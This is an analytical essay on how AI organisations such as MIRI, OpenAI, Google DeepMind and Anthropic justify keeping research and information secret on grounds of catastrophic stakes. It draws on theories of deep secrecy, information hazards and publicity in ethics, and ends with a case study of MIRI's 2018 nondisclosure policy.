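# How Safety-Motivated AI Organisations Justify Secrecy by the Stakes

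## Who keeps what from whom: the organisations and the kinds of secrecy

Several organisations that build or study advanced artificial intelligence hold that a mistake with the technology could be catastrophic. Some of their members have argued that they therefore may, or must, keep certain things from the public, competitors, governments and at times their own colleagues. This is a stakes-based justification for secrecy, an argument that disclosure would raise the risk of a very large harm. People who make this argument often also believe that their own group would handle the technology better than whoever would otherwise control it.

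Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a disaster from which humanity could never recover. Alignment research tries to make AI do what its makers intend, while capabilities research tries to make AI more powerful. Findings in one can help the other, which matters for secrecy because a researcher who publishes a safety result may also speed up the capabilities progress they fear. A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable AI models of its time. The word "lab" is slightly flattering because, as Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* points out, these are businesses with profit motives.

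### The organisations

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, is the oldest of the four main organisations in this history. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, to speed up progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Within about three years Yudkowsky came to see alignment as an unsolved problem, and the institute began working on it. MIRI now considers that effort a failure. It expects human extinction by default if companies build smarter-than-human AI, and it calls for a halt to AI development until someone solves alignment.

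Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Google acquired it in 2014 and merged it with Google Brain, its other large AI group, in 2023 to form Google DeepMind. The unit belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, as Quartz explains, so it answers to an ordinary shareholder-owned business. In its founding announcement, Google DeepMind described its task as building ever more capable and general AI "safely and responsibly".

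OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. It added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 and reorganised in October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, appoints every director of the for-profit and can replace them at any time. The for-profit is a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must consider a stated public purpose as well as shareholders' returns. When the reorganisation closed, the Foundation held 26% of the shares, Microsoft roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors the rest. The attorneys general of California and Delaware secured 20 concessions before letting the change proceed. One requires directors to consider only the mission in safety and security decisions, and Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the restructuring,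 considers it the most important.

Anthropic's founders, including its chief executive Dario Amodei, came from OpenAI (Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic files for IPO*). The company, founded in 2021, is a public benefit corporation whose stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which US law requires before a company sells shares to the public, describes how control is divided. A Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, elects a majority of the board. The founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most other stockholder matters through a single special share.

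The three companies each justify calling themselves safety-motivated by arguing that powerful AI is coming and that careful people should be among those who build it. Anthropic has the most developed version of this argument. Its *Making AI systems you can rely on* calls the company "safety-first" and says it wants to set off a "race to the top", in which developers have to compete on safety and security. MIRI's claim to the label now rests on opposing the whole effort to build powerful AI.

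Critics, including some close to the field, dispute the companies' claim. Transformer, a publication whose main funder is a large donor to AI safety work, calls it "safety-washing" when executives warn of catastrophe and then present themselves as the good people who must build the dangerous thing before bad people do. The AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who is also close to the field, complained in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the company was playing down both the danger and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, and observed that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. The Fletcher School at Tufts University has pointed out that a stock market listing would put OpenAI under more pressure to make money for shareholders. People can hold a fear sincerely and still run a business whose incentives conflict with it. "Safety-motivated" is therefore best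 read as a description of what these organisations say about themselves. Showing that they are more careful than others would need separate evidence.

Legal form also affects how much outsiders can learn without the organisation's cooperation. American nonprofits must file public documents with the tax authority every year. Anthropic never had to, and Willison (2026) could trace the wording of its mission only because Zach Stein-Perlman had obtained its incorporation papers from the State of Delaware. Anthropic promised the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity" in the 2021 version and humanity's long-term benefit in later ones. Going public required it to disclose much more, but those disclosures are designed for investors. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objected that the filing says little about the risks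 to everybody else, and proposed a second kind of prospectus to cover them.

### Degrees of concealment

"Secrecy" covers conduct ranging from ordinary discretion to fraud. For example, a carmaker that discovers its brakes fail on wet roads could conceal this in at least five ways.

| Degree of concealment | What the carmaker does | Where that leaves a driver |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Not publishing | Says openly that it keeps brake-test results internal | Knows that results exist and can press for them |
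| Sharing selectively | Gives the results to a regulator and to nobody else | Depends on the regulator to act |
| Hiding that a secret exists | Never mentions that it tested the brakes | Has no reason to ask |
| Misleading | Advertises its excellent dry-road results, all of them true | Believes something false on the strength of true statements |
| Lying | Announces that the brakes passed every test | Believes something false because the carmaker said it |

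OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), released with the language model GPT-4, clearly illustrates the two mildest degrees of secrecy. In it, OpenAI announced that it would give no further details of the model's size, design, hardware, computing power, training data or training method. It also planned to share more with selected outside parties, who would advise it on weighing competition and safety against the scientific value of openness.

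An organisation that chooses not to publish some of its work can easily mislead readers without noticing. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that staff faced a much lower bar for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its downsides. If that is right, every paper the company released could have been accurate, yet together they could have given readers too rosy a picture. But this is one person's account, and it doesn't show how large the effect was.

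### Shallow and deep secrets

The most closely studied step in the table is the one from openly withholding something to hiding that there is anything to withhold. *Deep Secrecy* (Pozen, 2010) applied to governments a distinction that the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele had drawn for private dealings in 1988. A secret is shallow when outsiders know that someone is withholding something from them, and deep when they do not know there is anything to ask about. An employee who learns that her boss held a closed-door meeting about her performance faces a shallow secret, because she can ask what her boss said. A surprise birthday party is a deep secret for as long as the guest of honour suspects nothing, which shows that deep secrets can be kind.

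Scheppele nonetheless thought deep secrets presumptively unjust. The target of a shallow secret can decide whether to investigate, but the target of a deep one cannot protect herself, however alert she is, because nothing prompts her to look. Scheppele thought the law should require disclosure of deep secrets unless the keeper has a compelling reason against it.

Pozen kept the moral point but rejected the sharp line. He placed secrets on a continuum of depth, according to how many people know that the secret exists, what sorts of people they are, how much they know, and how early they know it. Suppose, in one of his examples, that the CIA is plotting to assassinate a foreign prime minister. Telling a handful of Justice Department lawyers hardly changes the number of people who know, but it makes the secret much shallower, because the lawyers' job is to enforce the law and they may try to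 stop the plot. Telling the whole country the day after the killing is too late for anyone to influence the decision. By the same reasoning, one outside inspector might be a stronger check on an AI company than a thousand engineers who share its outlook, and news of a risky experiment is most useful before the experiment begins.

How deep a secret is also depends on how one describes it. Americans in the Second World War knew that their government was developing weapons, but hardly anyone outside the programme could have guessed that one of them was an atomic bomb. The secret was therefore shallow when described as a weapons programme but deep when described as a nuclear one. Similarly, people outside a frontier lab may know that it has unreleased models but have no idea what a particular model can do.

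An organisation can make its secrets shallower by publishing the rules under which it keeps them. MIRI did this in 2018, when it announced that it would keep its results internal by default. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* reported this as a first for an AI research group. Published rules have limits, however. Pozen cites the US government's wartime radiation experiments on human subjects. Everyone knew that the military had secrets, but knowing this gave nobody fair warning of the experiments.

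Applying the theory to companies rather than states takes some care. Citizens have a claim on their government's secrets because it acts in their name and spends their taxes, but strangers have no such claim on a private firm. Scheppele's original version, which concerns private parties, applies easily to people who deal with a company, such as its staff and directors. The general public's claim needs a different basis. It could rest on the danger that people bear without having agreed to it, or on the companies' own statements that they work for the benefit of humanity.

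### The audiences

Who is in the dark matters as much as how dark it is. Five audiences come up repeatedly:

- The public, which bears much of the risk and has the least access.
- Rivals, who could copy a method or hurry to match it.
- Governments, which can regulate and inspect, and which may also want the technology for themselves.
- Staff, who do the work and can object to it, refuse it or warn others, provided they know what it is for.
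- The board, which has a legal duty to supervise the executives and relies on them for most of its information. That reliance was at issue when OpenAI's board removed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023.

A company cannot tell the public something without also telling its rivals, so secrecy aimed at competitors usually affects everyone. But a good reason to withhold information from one audience may not apply to another. Fear that a competitor will copy a training method is a reason not to publish the method, but not a reason for executives to hide it from their own directors. OpenAI's Foundation can replace the directors of the for-profit, and Anthropic's Trust can remove most of Anthropic's board, but these powers are of little use if the people who hold them do not know what the executives have withheld.

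Selective sharing lets an organisation disclose information to some audiences and withhold it from others. Jess Whittlestone, then head of AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, favoured this approach for GPT-4. Vincent's *OpenAI co-founder on company’s past approach to openly sharing research* reports that Whittlestone thought OpenAI had good reasons for withholding details, but did not think individual companies should make such decisions. Whittlestone thought independent third parties should have a larger role in examining the risks and judging whether a release makes sense.

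### Stated reasons and motives

An organisation gives a safety reason for secrecy when it says that spreading the information would cause harm, because someone might build a dangerous system sooner or use an existing one to hurt people. Organisations of every kind also keep secrets for more ordinary reasons. A method that was expensive to develop is worth less once competitors have it. Embarrassing findings damage a reputation. The law protects personal data, and lawyers advise against publishing anything that might help someone sue. Pozen lists two further benefits that defenders of government secrecy claim, both of which apply to other organisations too: people speak more frankly in private, and a blanket rule of silence costs less to run than deciding about each document separately. Security against theft serves both safety and ordinary purposes, since the same measures protect a company's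 investment and keep a dangerous model away from criminals.

Concern for reputation may explain more of the secrecy than companies officially acknowledge. According to Transformer, from about 2022 companies such as DeepMind and OpenAI tightened their control over what staff could publish. A former OpenAI employee described a large review process in which policy, communications and legal staff searched drafts for unflattering implications. Most comments from outside the research team were about how the work would look, with few about its rigour. Some researchers avoided projects they did not expect to get through review.

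One decision can have several of these reasons behind it, and OpenAI's secrecy about GPT-4 is a well-documented case. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* cites both the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large models. Soon after the release, Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told Vincent that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side", though he expected this to change as models became more dangerous. He also told Fortune (2023) that the secrecy was mainly about competition. Others suspected a legal motive, because the text used to train language models probably includes copyrighted work. Sutskever answered that training data is technology, and that OpenAI withheld it for much the same reason as it withheld the model's size. He did not reply when Vincent asked whether OpenAI could state definitively that the data contained no pirated material.

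Sutskever's ranking of competition above safety deserves some weight, since a company seeking approval would be more likely to stress safety. But OpenAI's safety reason dates back to at least 2018, when Axios reported that the company had predicted in its charter that safety and security concerns would reduce its publishing. Even a long-held, sincere and sufficient reason may not be the one that the people who made the decision acted on.

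One way to test a stated reason for secrecy is to compare it with what the organisation withheld. Concern for safety gave OpenAI a fair case for keeping its training method private, but a weaker one for refusing to describe its data even in general terms. Ben Schmidt of the company Nomic AI said people needed that information to judge where the model would fail. Competition explains both omissions, and fear of lawsuits best explains the silence about data. The comparison therefore supports Sutskever's own ranking of the reasons, but only modestly, because a good description of the data could also have helped someone else build an equally powerful model with fewer precautions.

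## The argument from high stakes to secrecy

A safety reason for secrecy can be sound even if the people who give it have other motives, and a sincere reason can be mistaken. To judge the reason itself, it helps to have the whole argument laid out:

1. A catastrophe caused by advanced AI would do vast harm.
2. Disclosing this item, which might be a method, a test result or a plan, would make the catastrophe more likely.
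3. We would handle the item better than the people who would learn of it.
4. The people we leave uninformed have no claim that outweighs this danger.
5. So we should conceal the item.

The first three premises are mainly empirical, but they also depend on values. Someone who counts the loss of all future generations will put the harm far higher than someone who counts only people now alive, and judging what is "better" requires some standard of good handling. Premise 4 is moral. The conclusion also depends on an unstated moral assumption that one ought to choose the course with the lowest expected harm unless doing so would violate somebody's claim.

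Premise 2 needs separate evidence for each item. A person can be right that AI might kill everyone and still have no good reason to hide a particular document. Premise 3 can stop being true. In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) notes that many physicists joined the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, because they feared that Hitler would get the weapon first. Their fear was reasonable but turned out to be unfounded. Richard Feynman, one of those physicists, thought it had been right to join but a moral failure not to reconsider once it was clear that Germany had no bomb. An AI company that hides its work because a less careful rival is close behind has a similar duty to keep checking whether that is still true.

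None of the five steps mentions the harm that secrecy might cause. Premise 3 comes closest, but a group can be more careful than its rivals and still make mistakes that outsiders would have caught.

### Weighing disclosure against concealment

A simple decision rule shows the omission. It is a reconstruction of the reasoning with made-up numbers, not any organisation's policy. Let L be the loss in a catastrophe, d the increase in its probability from disclosing the item, and c the increase from concealing it. Concealment can add to the risk through lost scrutiny, uncorrected errors, abuse of power, and distrust when the secret comes out. Let b be the ordinary benefit of disclosure, such as useful science or better-informed customers.

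Disclosure then has an expected cost of d × L. Concealment has an expected cost of c × L, and it also forgoes b. The organisation should therefore conceal the item if

(d − c)L > b

The overall probability of catastrophe does not appear in the rule because it is the same on both sides. Estimating that probability at 50% rather than 1% does not by itself give an organisation a better case for secrecy.

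| L | d | c | (d − c)L | b | Better choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.1% | 2 | 1 | Conceal |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.4% | −1 | 1 | Disclose |
| 10,000 | 0.3% | 0.1% | 20 | 1 | Conceal |
| 10,000 | 0.3% | 0.4% | −10 | 1 | Disclose |

Multiplying the stakes by ten changes neither decision. It makes b almost irrelevant and strengthens whichever safety case was already better. The size of the catastrophe is therefore a good answer to the complaint that secrecy slows science or inconveniences customers, but not to the objection that secrecy makes the catastrophe more likely, because higher stakes strengthen that objection too.

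The case for concealment then depends on whether d is larger than c, and the secret-keeper usually estimates both alone. c is harder to estimate because it consists largely of mistakes that the company has not noticed, whereas the company can picture a particular competitor copying a particular method. In the first row of the table, the case for concealment disappears once c reaches 0.2%, so an error of a tenth of a percentage point would undo it, and nobody can estimate the probability of an unprecedented disaster that precisely.

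Defenders of secrecy have a good reply to this uncertainty. Disclosure cannot be undone, so it makes sense to wait, and keep the option of disclosing later, when d and c look about equal. Waiting also guards against the unilateralist's curse, in which the most optimistic of several groups decides for all of them. But the reply does not work for information such as a warning about a flaw, which is useless after the flaw has caused the disaster.

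Companies also rarely have to choose between full disclosure and full concealment. Suppose that in the second row the company tells one outside inspector, and that leaks and remaining errors together then add 0.15% to the probability of catastrophe. The expected loss, including the forgone benefit, is 2.5, compared with 3 for full disclosure and 5 for full concealment.

### How true information can do harm

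Bostrom's paper is the standard source for the idea behind premise 2. It defines an information hazard as a risk from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Bostrom catalogues these hazards but does not try to measure how common or serious they are, or to weigh them against the benefits of information. The paper can therefore show that disclosure is sometimes dangerous, but not that it is more dangerous than concealment.

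Five of the types bear directly on AI. The examples in the right-hand column below are illustrations and do not come from Bostrom.

| Type of hazard | Where the danger lies | A possible case in AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data | In specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen | A complete recipe for training a dangerous model |
| Idea | In a general idea, even without details, or in proof that something is possible | News that a certain approach works |
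| Attention | In pointing to facts that are already public | A report on which known method most worries experts |
| Enemy | In strengthening someone who may intend harm | Attack software in the hands of a hostile state |
| Development | In new capabilities that can lead to accidents or abuse, whoever has them | A technique that makes every developer's models much more powerful |

Idea hazards limit what partial secrecy can achieve. A company that hides its method but shows the result has already told competitors that the thing can be done, which may be the most useful fact for them to know. Because of attention hazards, the fact that something is already public does not always justify discussing it. But secrecy can also draw attention. An adversary who discovers an attempt to hide an idea may infer that the idea is valuable and work harder on it. Bostrom's example of a failed suppression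 is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it.

Bostrom also describes a competitiveness hazard, in which a rival gains an advantage without meaning any harm, as when a job applicant gets the job by knowing more than the others. Companies have good reason to fear this, but it is not in itself a danger to anyone else. One can separate it from a safety concern by asking whether the disclosure would still be dangerous if everyone who learned the information were as careful as the discloser. If so, the information is hazardous in itself; otherwise, the case for secrecy rests entirely on premise 3.

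The paper gives evidence on both sides about how secrecy affects the people who practise it. Bostrom warns that "secrecy breeds corruption" and that restrictions on information have often served special interests. He quotes Arthur Kantrowitz's observation that insiders gain status and power from their access to secrets and so tend to see publication as a threat to national security. Kantrowitz thought that openness, at least in peacetime, would even make a country militarily stronger. On the other side, Bostrom cites a study of the Federal Reserve committee that sets American monetary policy. After the committee began to publish detailed transcripts, members voiced less dissent and the quality of debate seemed to fall. This is a reason to let people with the power to object talk in private, but not to hide things from them.

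An organisation can also avoid making a dangerous discovery in the first place. Bostrom imagines a country that leads the world in weapons but can keep only about one generation of them secret. Developing new generations faster would not extend its lead, and would leave both the country and its rivals with more destructive arsenals. The argument from high stakes leaves out this option because it starts with an item that the organisation already has. A frontier lab that fears what others would do with its next method could decide not to look for it, but will see little point in abstaining if it believes others will soon find the method anyway.

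Bostrom did not settle whether society should restrict dangerous inquiry or defend openness almost without limit. He thought that if society does restrict inquiry, outsiders should help decide which fields, since scholars are biased in favour of their own. He also suggested that the best reason for uncompromising openness may itself be an information hazard, namely that people who make convenient exceptions for themselves may weaken fragile norms of truthfulness for everyone.

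### Withholding and deceiving

Premise 4 concerns what an organisation owes the people it leaves uninformed, which may depend on whether it withholds information or misleads them. The philosopher Sissela Bok allowed far more withholding than deception. In *Lying* (1978), she argued that every lie needs a justification that would satisfy a public of reasonable people. In her later book *Secrets*, she held that keeping a secret is not wrong in itself, though it can become so.

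The boundary between secrecy and deception is easy to blur. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, in *Secrecy in Consequentialism* (2010), retell a case from Bok's work. A Catholic textbook of medical ethics advised doctors and nurses that if a feverish patient asked about his temperature and the truth might alarm him, they could say it was normal today and silently add that it was normal for someone in his condition. Under the doctrine of mental reservation, the silent addition saved the speaker from the sin of lying, but the patient still ended up with a false belief. A company does much the same if it announces that a model passed its safety tests but doesn't disclose that it dropped the tests the model failed.

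The boldest defence of secrecy comes from utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness overall. In *Methods of Ethics*, first published in 1874, Henry Sidgwick argued that an act may be right if done in secret even though it would be wrong to do or recommend it openly, a view known as esoteric morality. Some rules do good as long as most people keep them, and a few exceptions may do more good than harm if they stay rare. Society can openly permit celibacy because the wish to marry is strong enough to keep the population up. But if everyone knew that lies were acceptable, the feeling that holds people back from lying would fade, so exceptions to the rule against lying would have to stay hidden. Sidgwick also concluded that utilitarians should keep this doctrine itself fairly secret.

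Sidgwick thus allows both withholding information and deceiving people, but with heavy qualifications. He thought a conscientious person could very rarely be confident that a private exception to a moral rule would do no harm on the whole. Public disapproval cannot restrain wrongdoing that nobody knows about, and concealment usually damages the concealer's own habits of truthfulness. He added that when a profession or other group has relaxed a moral rule for itself, examination usually shows that it did so for its members' convenience rather than the good of the community. This concern applies well to the AI industry, where secrecy is also profitable.

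The British philosopher Bernard Williams dismissed the doctrine as "Government House utilitarianism", after the official residences of colonial governors. De Lazari-Radek and Singer explain the objection by describing colonial administrators debating how best to rule the local people. Because the administrators are manipulating those people, they can consult only one another and the imperial government. With nobody to contradict them, they tend to persuade themselves that whatever suits the empire is best for everyone.

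On this reading, Williams's complaint counts heavily against deception and deep secrets. It counts less against shallow secrets, because people can still argue about whether anyone should keep them. However, *Government House Moral Theory* (2021) tries to derive from Williams's work a complete ban on officials giving false reasons for their policies, and concludes that none of the arguments succeeds. It is a chapter of *Secret Government*, a book critical of demands for publicity.

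De Lazari-Radek and Singer defend Sidgwick and consider esoteric morality a necessary part of consequentialism, the broader family of theories that judge acts by their results. In one of their cases, a general secretly spares a deserter who has two small children and has the records destroyed, because the army would fight less well if soldiers knew that such men went unpunished. In a much harder case, a surgeon could kill a patient undetected and use the organs to save four others. They accept that the killing would be right if perfect secrecy were certain and nothing else went wrong, but add that real doctors never have such certainty, and that the more often doctors did this, the more likely the public would be to find out. They conclude that it is probably better to tell doctors, even in private, never to consider such a killing.

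Their defence therefore gives an actual organisation much less licence than it first appears to. They list five reasons for consequentialists to favour openness in most cases:

- Societies work better with a shared moral code, and trust makes them more prosperous.
- Open discussion exposes bad plans.
- Elites find it easy to justify privileges that harm everyone else.
- Moral education is mostly public, so most of morality has to be public too.
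- People prefer not to be deceived, and on some versions of utilitarianism deception makes their lives worse even if they never discover it.

Most of these belong under c in the decision rule, or under the harms of secrecy more generally. De Lazari-Radek and Singer also require anyone who practises esoteric morality to accept that others in relevantly similar circumstances may secretly do the same. A company that deceives the public because it believes itself unusually responsible would have to accept the same deception from a rival with equally good grounds for believing this about itself.

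Even defending deception in public can make a person harder to believe, as the economist Bryan Caplan's post *Singer and the Noble Lie* illustrates. In a debate with Caplan, Singer suggested that people give about 10% of their income to charity, far less than Singer had once demanded. Caplan then read the paper on esoteric morality and judged it "all but certain" that Singer was feigning moderation for the greater good. A commenter suggested that Singer had merely changed emphasis. Caplan may well be wrong, but a denial from Singer would hardly settle the matter. AI companies would face the same difficulty if they were known to believe that high stakes can justify lying.

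### Rules that can be stated openly

Several philosophers reject esoteric morality by requiring that moral principles be public. John Rawls applied this condition to all ethical principles and thought it followed naturally from seeing morality as a kind of agreement. Brad Hooker explains in *Publicity in Morality* (2010) that the condition requires moral rules to be suitable for people to know widely, teach to children and use in justifying their conduct to others. Because the requirement applies to rules, it leaves room for particular secrets, such as the confidences doctors keep under a rule that everybody knows. A rule that lets companies lie about danger whenever they judge the stakes high enough would be much harder to teach openly, because people who knew of it would discount the companies' reassurances.

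De Lazari-Radek and Singer object that Rawls cannot settle whether an act can be right only in secret by making publicity part of the definition of morality, because that is a real moral question. Their reply to Hooker matters more for AI. Hooker thinks people should follow the rules whose general acceptance would have the best results, and that deceiving people paternalistically is wrong even when it would do the most good. But one of these rules is to prevent disasters, and it can override the others. De Lazari-Radek and Singer point out that preventing a disaster will sometimes require deception. They imagine a soldier clever enough to know when resistance is hopeless, whose comrades can defend their country only if they never retreat without orders. If he flees a hopeless battle and then explains his reasons on television, he may destroy the discipline on which the country depends, so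 he may have to lie.

If this reply succeeds, very high stakes weaken one of the main barriers to deception, since human extinction is a disaster by any definition. But the soldier's case is convincing only because, in the story, his judgement is certain to be correct. An AI company has no such certainty. It would need good evidence that the lie would prevent the disaster, as well as evidence that the disaster was possible.

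Immanuel Kant's 1795 version of the publicity requirement is a thought experiment. An action that affects other people's rights is wrong if the principle behind it is incompatible with publicity. Kant's examples are mostly plans that would fail if announced. A large state that declared that it intended to take over small neighbours would drive them into an alliance against it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) explains that the test applies to the principle, not to each act or document, so it can allow actual secrecy. The police can announce that they carry out surprise raids while keeping the date of a raid on the mafia secret. By the same reasoning, MIRI could keep its results private after publishing its policy of doing so.

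An organisation can even hide whether a secret exists without lying about it. Under American freedom-of-information law, an agency may refuse to confirm or deny that it has a document, which lawyers call a Glomar response. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this is compatible with Kant's test if the public can debate the permitted grounds for refusal and there are procedures to check how officials use them. A frontier lab could similarly refuse to answer any questions about unreleased models. It would have to refuse even when it had nothing to hide, because otherwise each refusal would reveal that it was hiding something.

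Lying is harder to justify. Sidgwick reports Kant's objection that a liar destroys his own dignity as a human being. Lies also seem to fail the publicity test, since a lie is useless once everyone knows that the speaker would tell it. Sidgwick was not persuaded by this second argument and replied that a loss of confidence in what people say is not always an evil. For example, a voter might rightly lie when asked how he voted in a secret ballot, and if people learn to distrust all such answers, the ballot becomes more secret still. Safety assurances are different, because the public needs to be able to believe them. A company that lied to protect its secrets would make its true warnings less credible as well.

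Kant's test is also weaker when one party is very powerful. He thought a ruler with irresistible power could openly threaten to execute rebels, because announcing the plan would not frustrate it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that the more powerful a despot is, the more of the despot's principles will pass the test. An AI company that nobody could stop might likewise announce that it would withhold whatever it pleased, and lose nothing. Publishing a secrecy policy protects people only if they can act on their objections.

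## Withholding research that might speed up dangerous AI

When MIRI announced its secrecy policy in November 2018, it also published its reasons and the drawbacks it expected, so the policy is unusually well documented. As a nonprofit with no product to protect, MIRI had less commercial reason for secrecy than a frontier lab.

### How MIRI's policy worked

Nate Soares (2018), then MIRI's executive director, explained the policy in a post that several colleagues helped to write. MIRI's research would be "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning that most results would stay inside the organisation unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit to safety. MIRI had already been cautious about publishing. For instance, before it published logical induction, a method for assigning sensible probabilities to unproven mathematical statements, it checked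 that the method was not dangerous. Under the new policy, researchers needed a reason to publish a result rather than a reason to keep it private.

MIRI's secrecy policy also changed when researchers checked whether an idea was safe to share. They had worried about this before telling each other, but now they could tell colleagues at once and consider safety only when someone proposed telling outsiders. MIRI set up "closed" rooms and retreats, where everyone understood that no idea would leave without a slow approval process and the active support of all present. Instead of publishing a result, MIRI could share it only with other closed safety groups or with projects whose caution it trusted.

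The policy mainly protected a programme that MIRI had begun in 2017. Its researchers were looking for an alternative to gradient descent, the method that trains modern AI systems through a very large number of small adjustments that each slightly reduce the system's errors. MIRI thought that systems made this way were too opaque to align, and wanted foundations that people could understand from the start. The secrecy was fairly limited, since MIRI withheld the technical details but disclosed the programme's aim and even that much of its code was written in the programming language Haskell.

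### Five reasons, not all of them about danger

Soares described MIRI's work as "deconfusion", meaning learning to think about a topic without accidentally talking nonsense. A ten-year-old who wonders what happens if you subtract infinity from both sides of an equation is confused in this sense, as were the best mathematicians of 1700. Soares thought that everyone, including MIRI, was still similarly confused about what it means to aim a powerful AI at a goal. Most of his reasons for secrecy depend on this view of the work.

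The first reason he gave was that MIRI did not know how long it had before AGI arrived, so it wanted its researchers to spend their time producing new results rather than explaining old ones.

Soares also thought that outsiders would gain little from half-formed ideas. He considered MIRI's research at the time to be, at best, like the hundreds of pages of laboratory notes in which the physicist Michael Faraday recorded his discoveries about electricity and magnetism. James Clerk Maxwell later condensed those notes into a few equations, and most scientists could safely skip the notes and wait for the equations. Machine learning researchers had no practical use for logical induction, and people who had read MIRI's papers often misunderstood the papers' purpose.

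A smaller reason for withholding research was to help researchers focus. Researchers who expect an audience spend effort on how their work will look, and Soares noted that many start-up founders find it useful to work in private for the same reason.

The remaining two reasons do concern danger. The first is that an insight about alignment might also help people build more powerful AI. The second is that MIRI's researchers, knowing this, tended to flinch away from ideas whose consequences they had not yet thought through. They reported thinking more freely in the closed rooms. Soares argued that researchers who allow themselves only publishable ideas will avoid everything that is "only probably safe", which may include most of the insights they need. His evidence was researchers' accounts of their own thinking, including his own. MIRI did not report comparing what they produced with and without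 secrecy.

The reasons differ in how much secrecy they can support. The assessments in this table are not Soares's own.

| Reason | Does it assume the findings are dangerous? | How long can it justify withholding a result? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Haste | No | Until someone has time to write it up |
| Little use to outsiders | No | Until the idea is clear enough to explain |
| Focus | No | While the work is under way |
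| Possible help to capabilities | Yes | As long as the danger lasts |
| Freer thinking | Yes, or at least that researchers fear they are | Until a later review finds the result safe to release |

The first three reasons would apply to almost any small research group, and they support publishing late. Only the possibility of helping capabilities research can justify withholding a finished, useful result indefinitely. The high stakes are used as a reason both to hurry and to keep quiet, and the two are in tension. Soares acknowledged that if existing methods were close to producing AGI, MIRI's theories would have little time to influence capabilities research, so publishing them would be less dangerous. The danger is greatest if AGI is far away, when there is less need to hurry. He answered that MIRI's staff disagreed about how much time was left, and that he did not want a policy that was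 safe only if AGI was near.

### Interval arithmetic and probability theory

Soares used two comparisons from mathematics to explain why some alignment insights might be dangerous and others might not. The harmless one is interval arithmetic. Computers round most numbers, and the errors can build up over a long calculation. Interval arithmetic keeps track of them by replacing each number with a lower and an upper bound. If a number lies between 4 and 9, for example, its square root lies between 2 and 3. The method makes a calculation more trustworthy but no faster, so discovering it posed no risk of speeding up the calculations on which modern AI depends. Soares wrote that if MIRI's insights turned out to be like this, MIRI should spread them as widely as possible and encourage AI developers to use them.

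An alignment insight would be worrying if it resembled probability theory. Probability and statistics were central to how people discovered machine learning, and researchers still use them to understand their algorithms. Yet nobody can sort pictures of cats with probability theory alone, and a programmer can build a system that sorts them without thinking much about the theory. An alignment insight of this kind could start new lines of capabilities research, and it is much less clear that distributing it widely would do good.

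MIRI could not tell in advance which kind of insight it would find. Soares thought it very hard to know what ideas might follow five or ten years after a discovery, and concluded that MIRI should be conservative and accept potentially very long delays. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) supports his view that prediction is hard, noting that the field still has no strong basis for forecasting how the inputs to AI development will affect what models can do.

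But if nobody can foresee which capabilities an insight will unlock, nobody can foresee which safety methods it will unlock either, and other alignment researchers cannot build on a theory they have never seen. The comparison with probability theory also applies to almost any deep idea about reasoning, so an organisation that treats each insight as dangerous until someone proves it harmless may never be able to publish. In terms of the earlier decision rule, the comparison gives a good reason to think that d, the added risk from disclosure, is greater than zero, but it does not show that d is greater than c, the added risk from concealment.

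### The costs MIRI accepted

Soares listed five ways in which the policy would make MIRI's own work harder:

- It would be harder to attract and assess new researchers, because MIRI would have fewer chances to try out collaborations.
- Researchers elsewhere would make slower progress without MIRI's latest insights.
- MIRI would get fewer ideas and less feedback from visitors and outside scientists.
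- Prospective donors would find it harder to know whether the work deserved support.
- Keeping research private would bring social costs and administrative overhead.

Soares expected MIRI's policy of withholding research to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would work hard to offset the damage to recruitment, and he was not very worried about slowing down outsiders, since he thought they were getting little from MIRI's research anyway. He expected most of the other drawbacks to remain in full. MIRI had not adopted the policy years earlier because of these drawbacks, and did so in 2018 partly because money had become less scarce and public outreach no longer seemed to be what it did best. Soares also conceded that the longer MIRI withheld a result, the less time others would have to use it and the more likely they were to waste effort rediscovering it.

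This list is candid, but it treats lost feedback only as something that slows progress. Feedback also protects a group from spending years on a mistaken theory, so its loss should also count under c in the decision rule.

### What became of the research

In December 2019 MIRI reported steady progress on the secret programme but disappointment with its concrete results. A year later, Soares wrote in MIRI (2020) that the programme had "largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as MIRI's main focus. He did not know whether the cause was poor execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the underlying theory. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the work and others moved on to new experiments.

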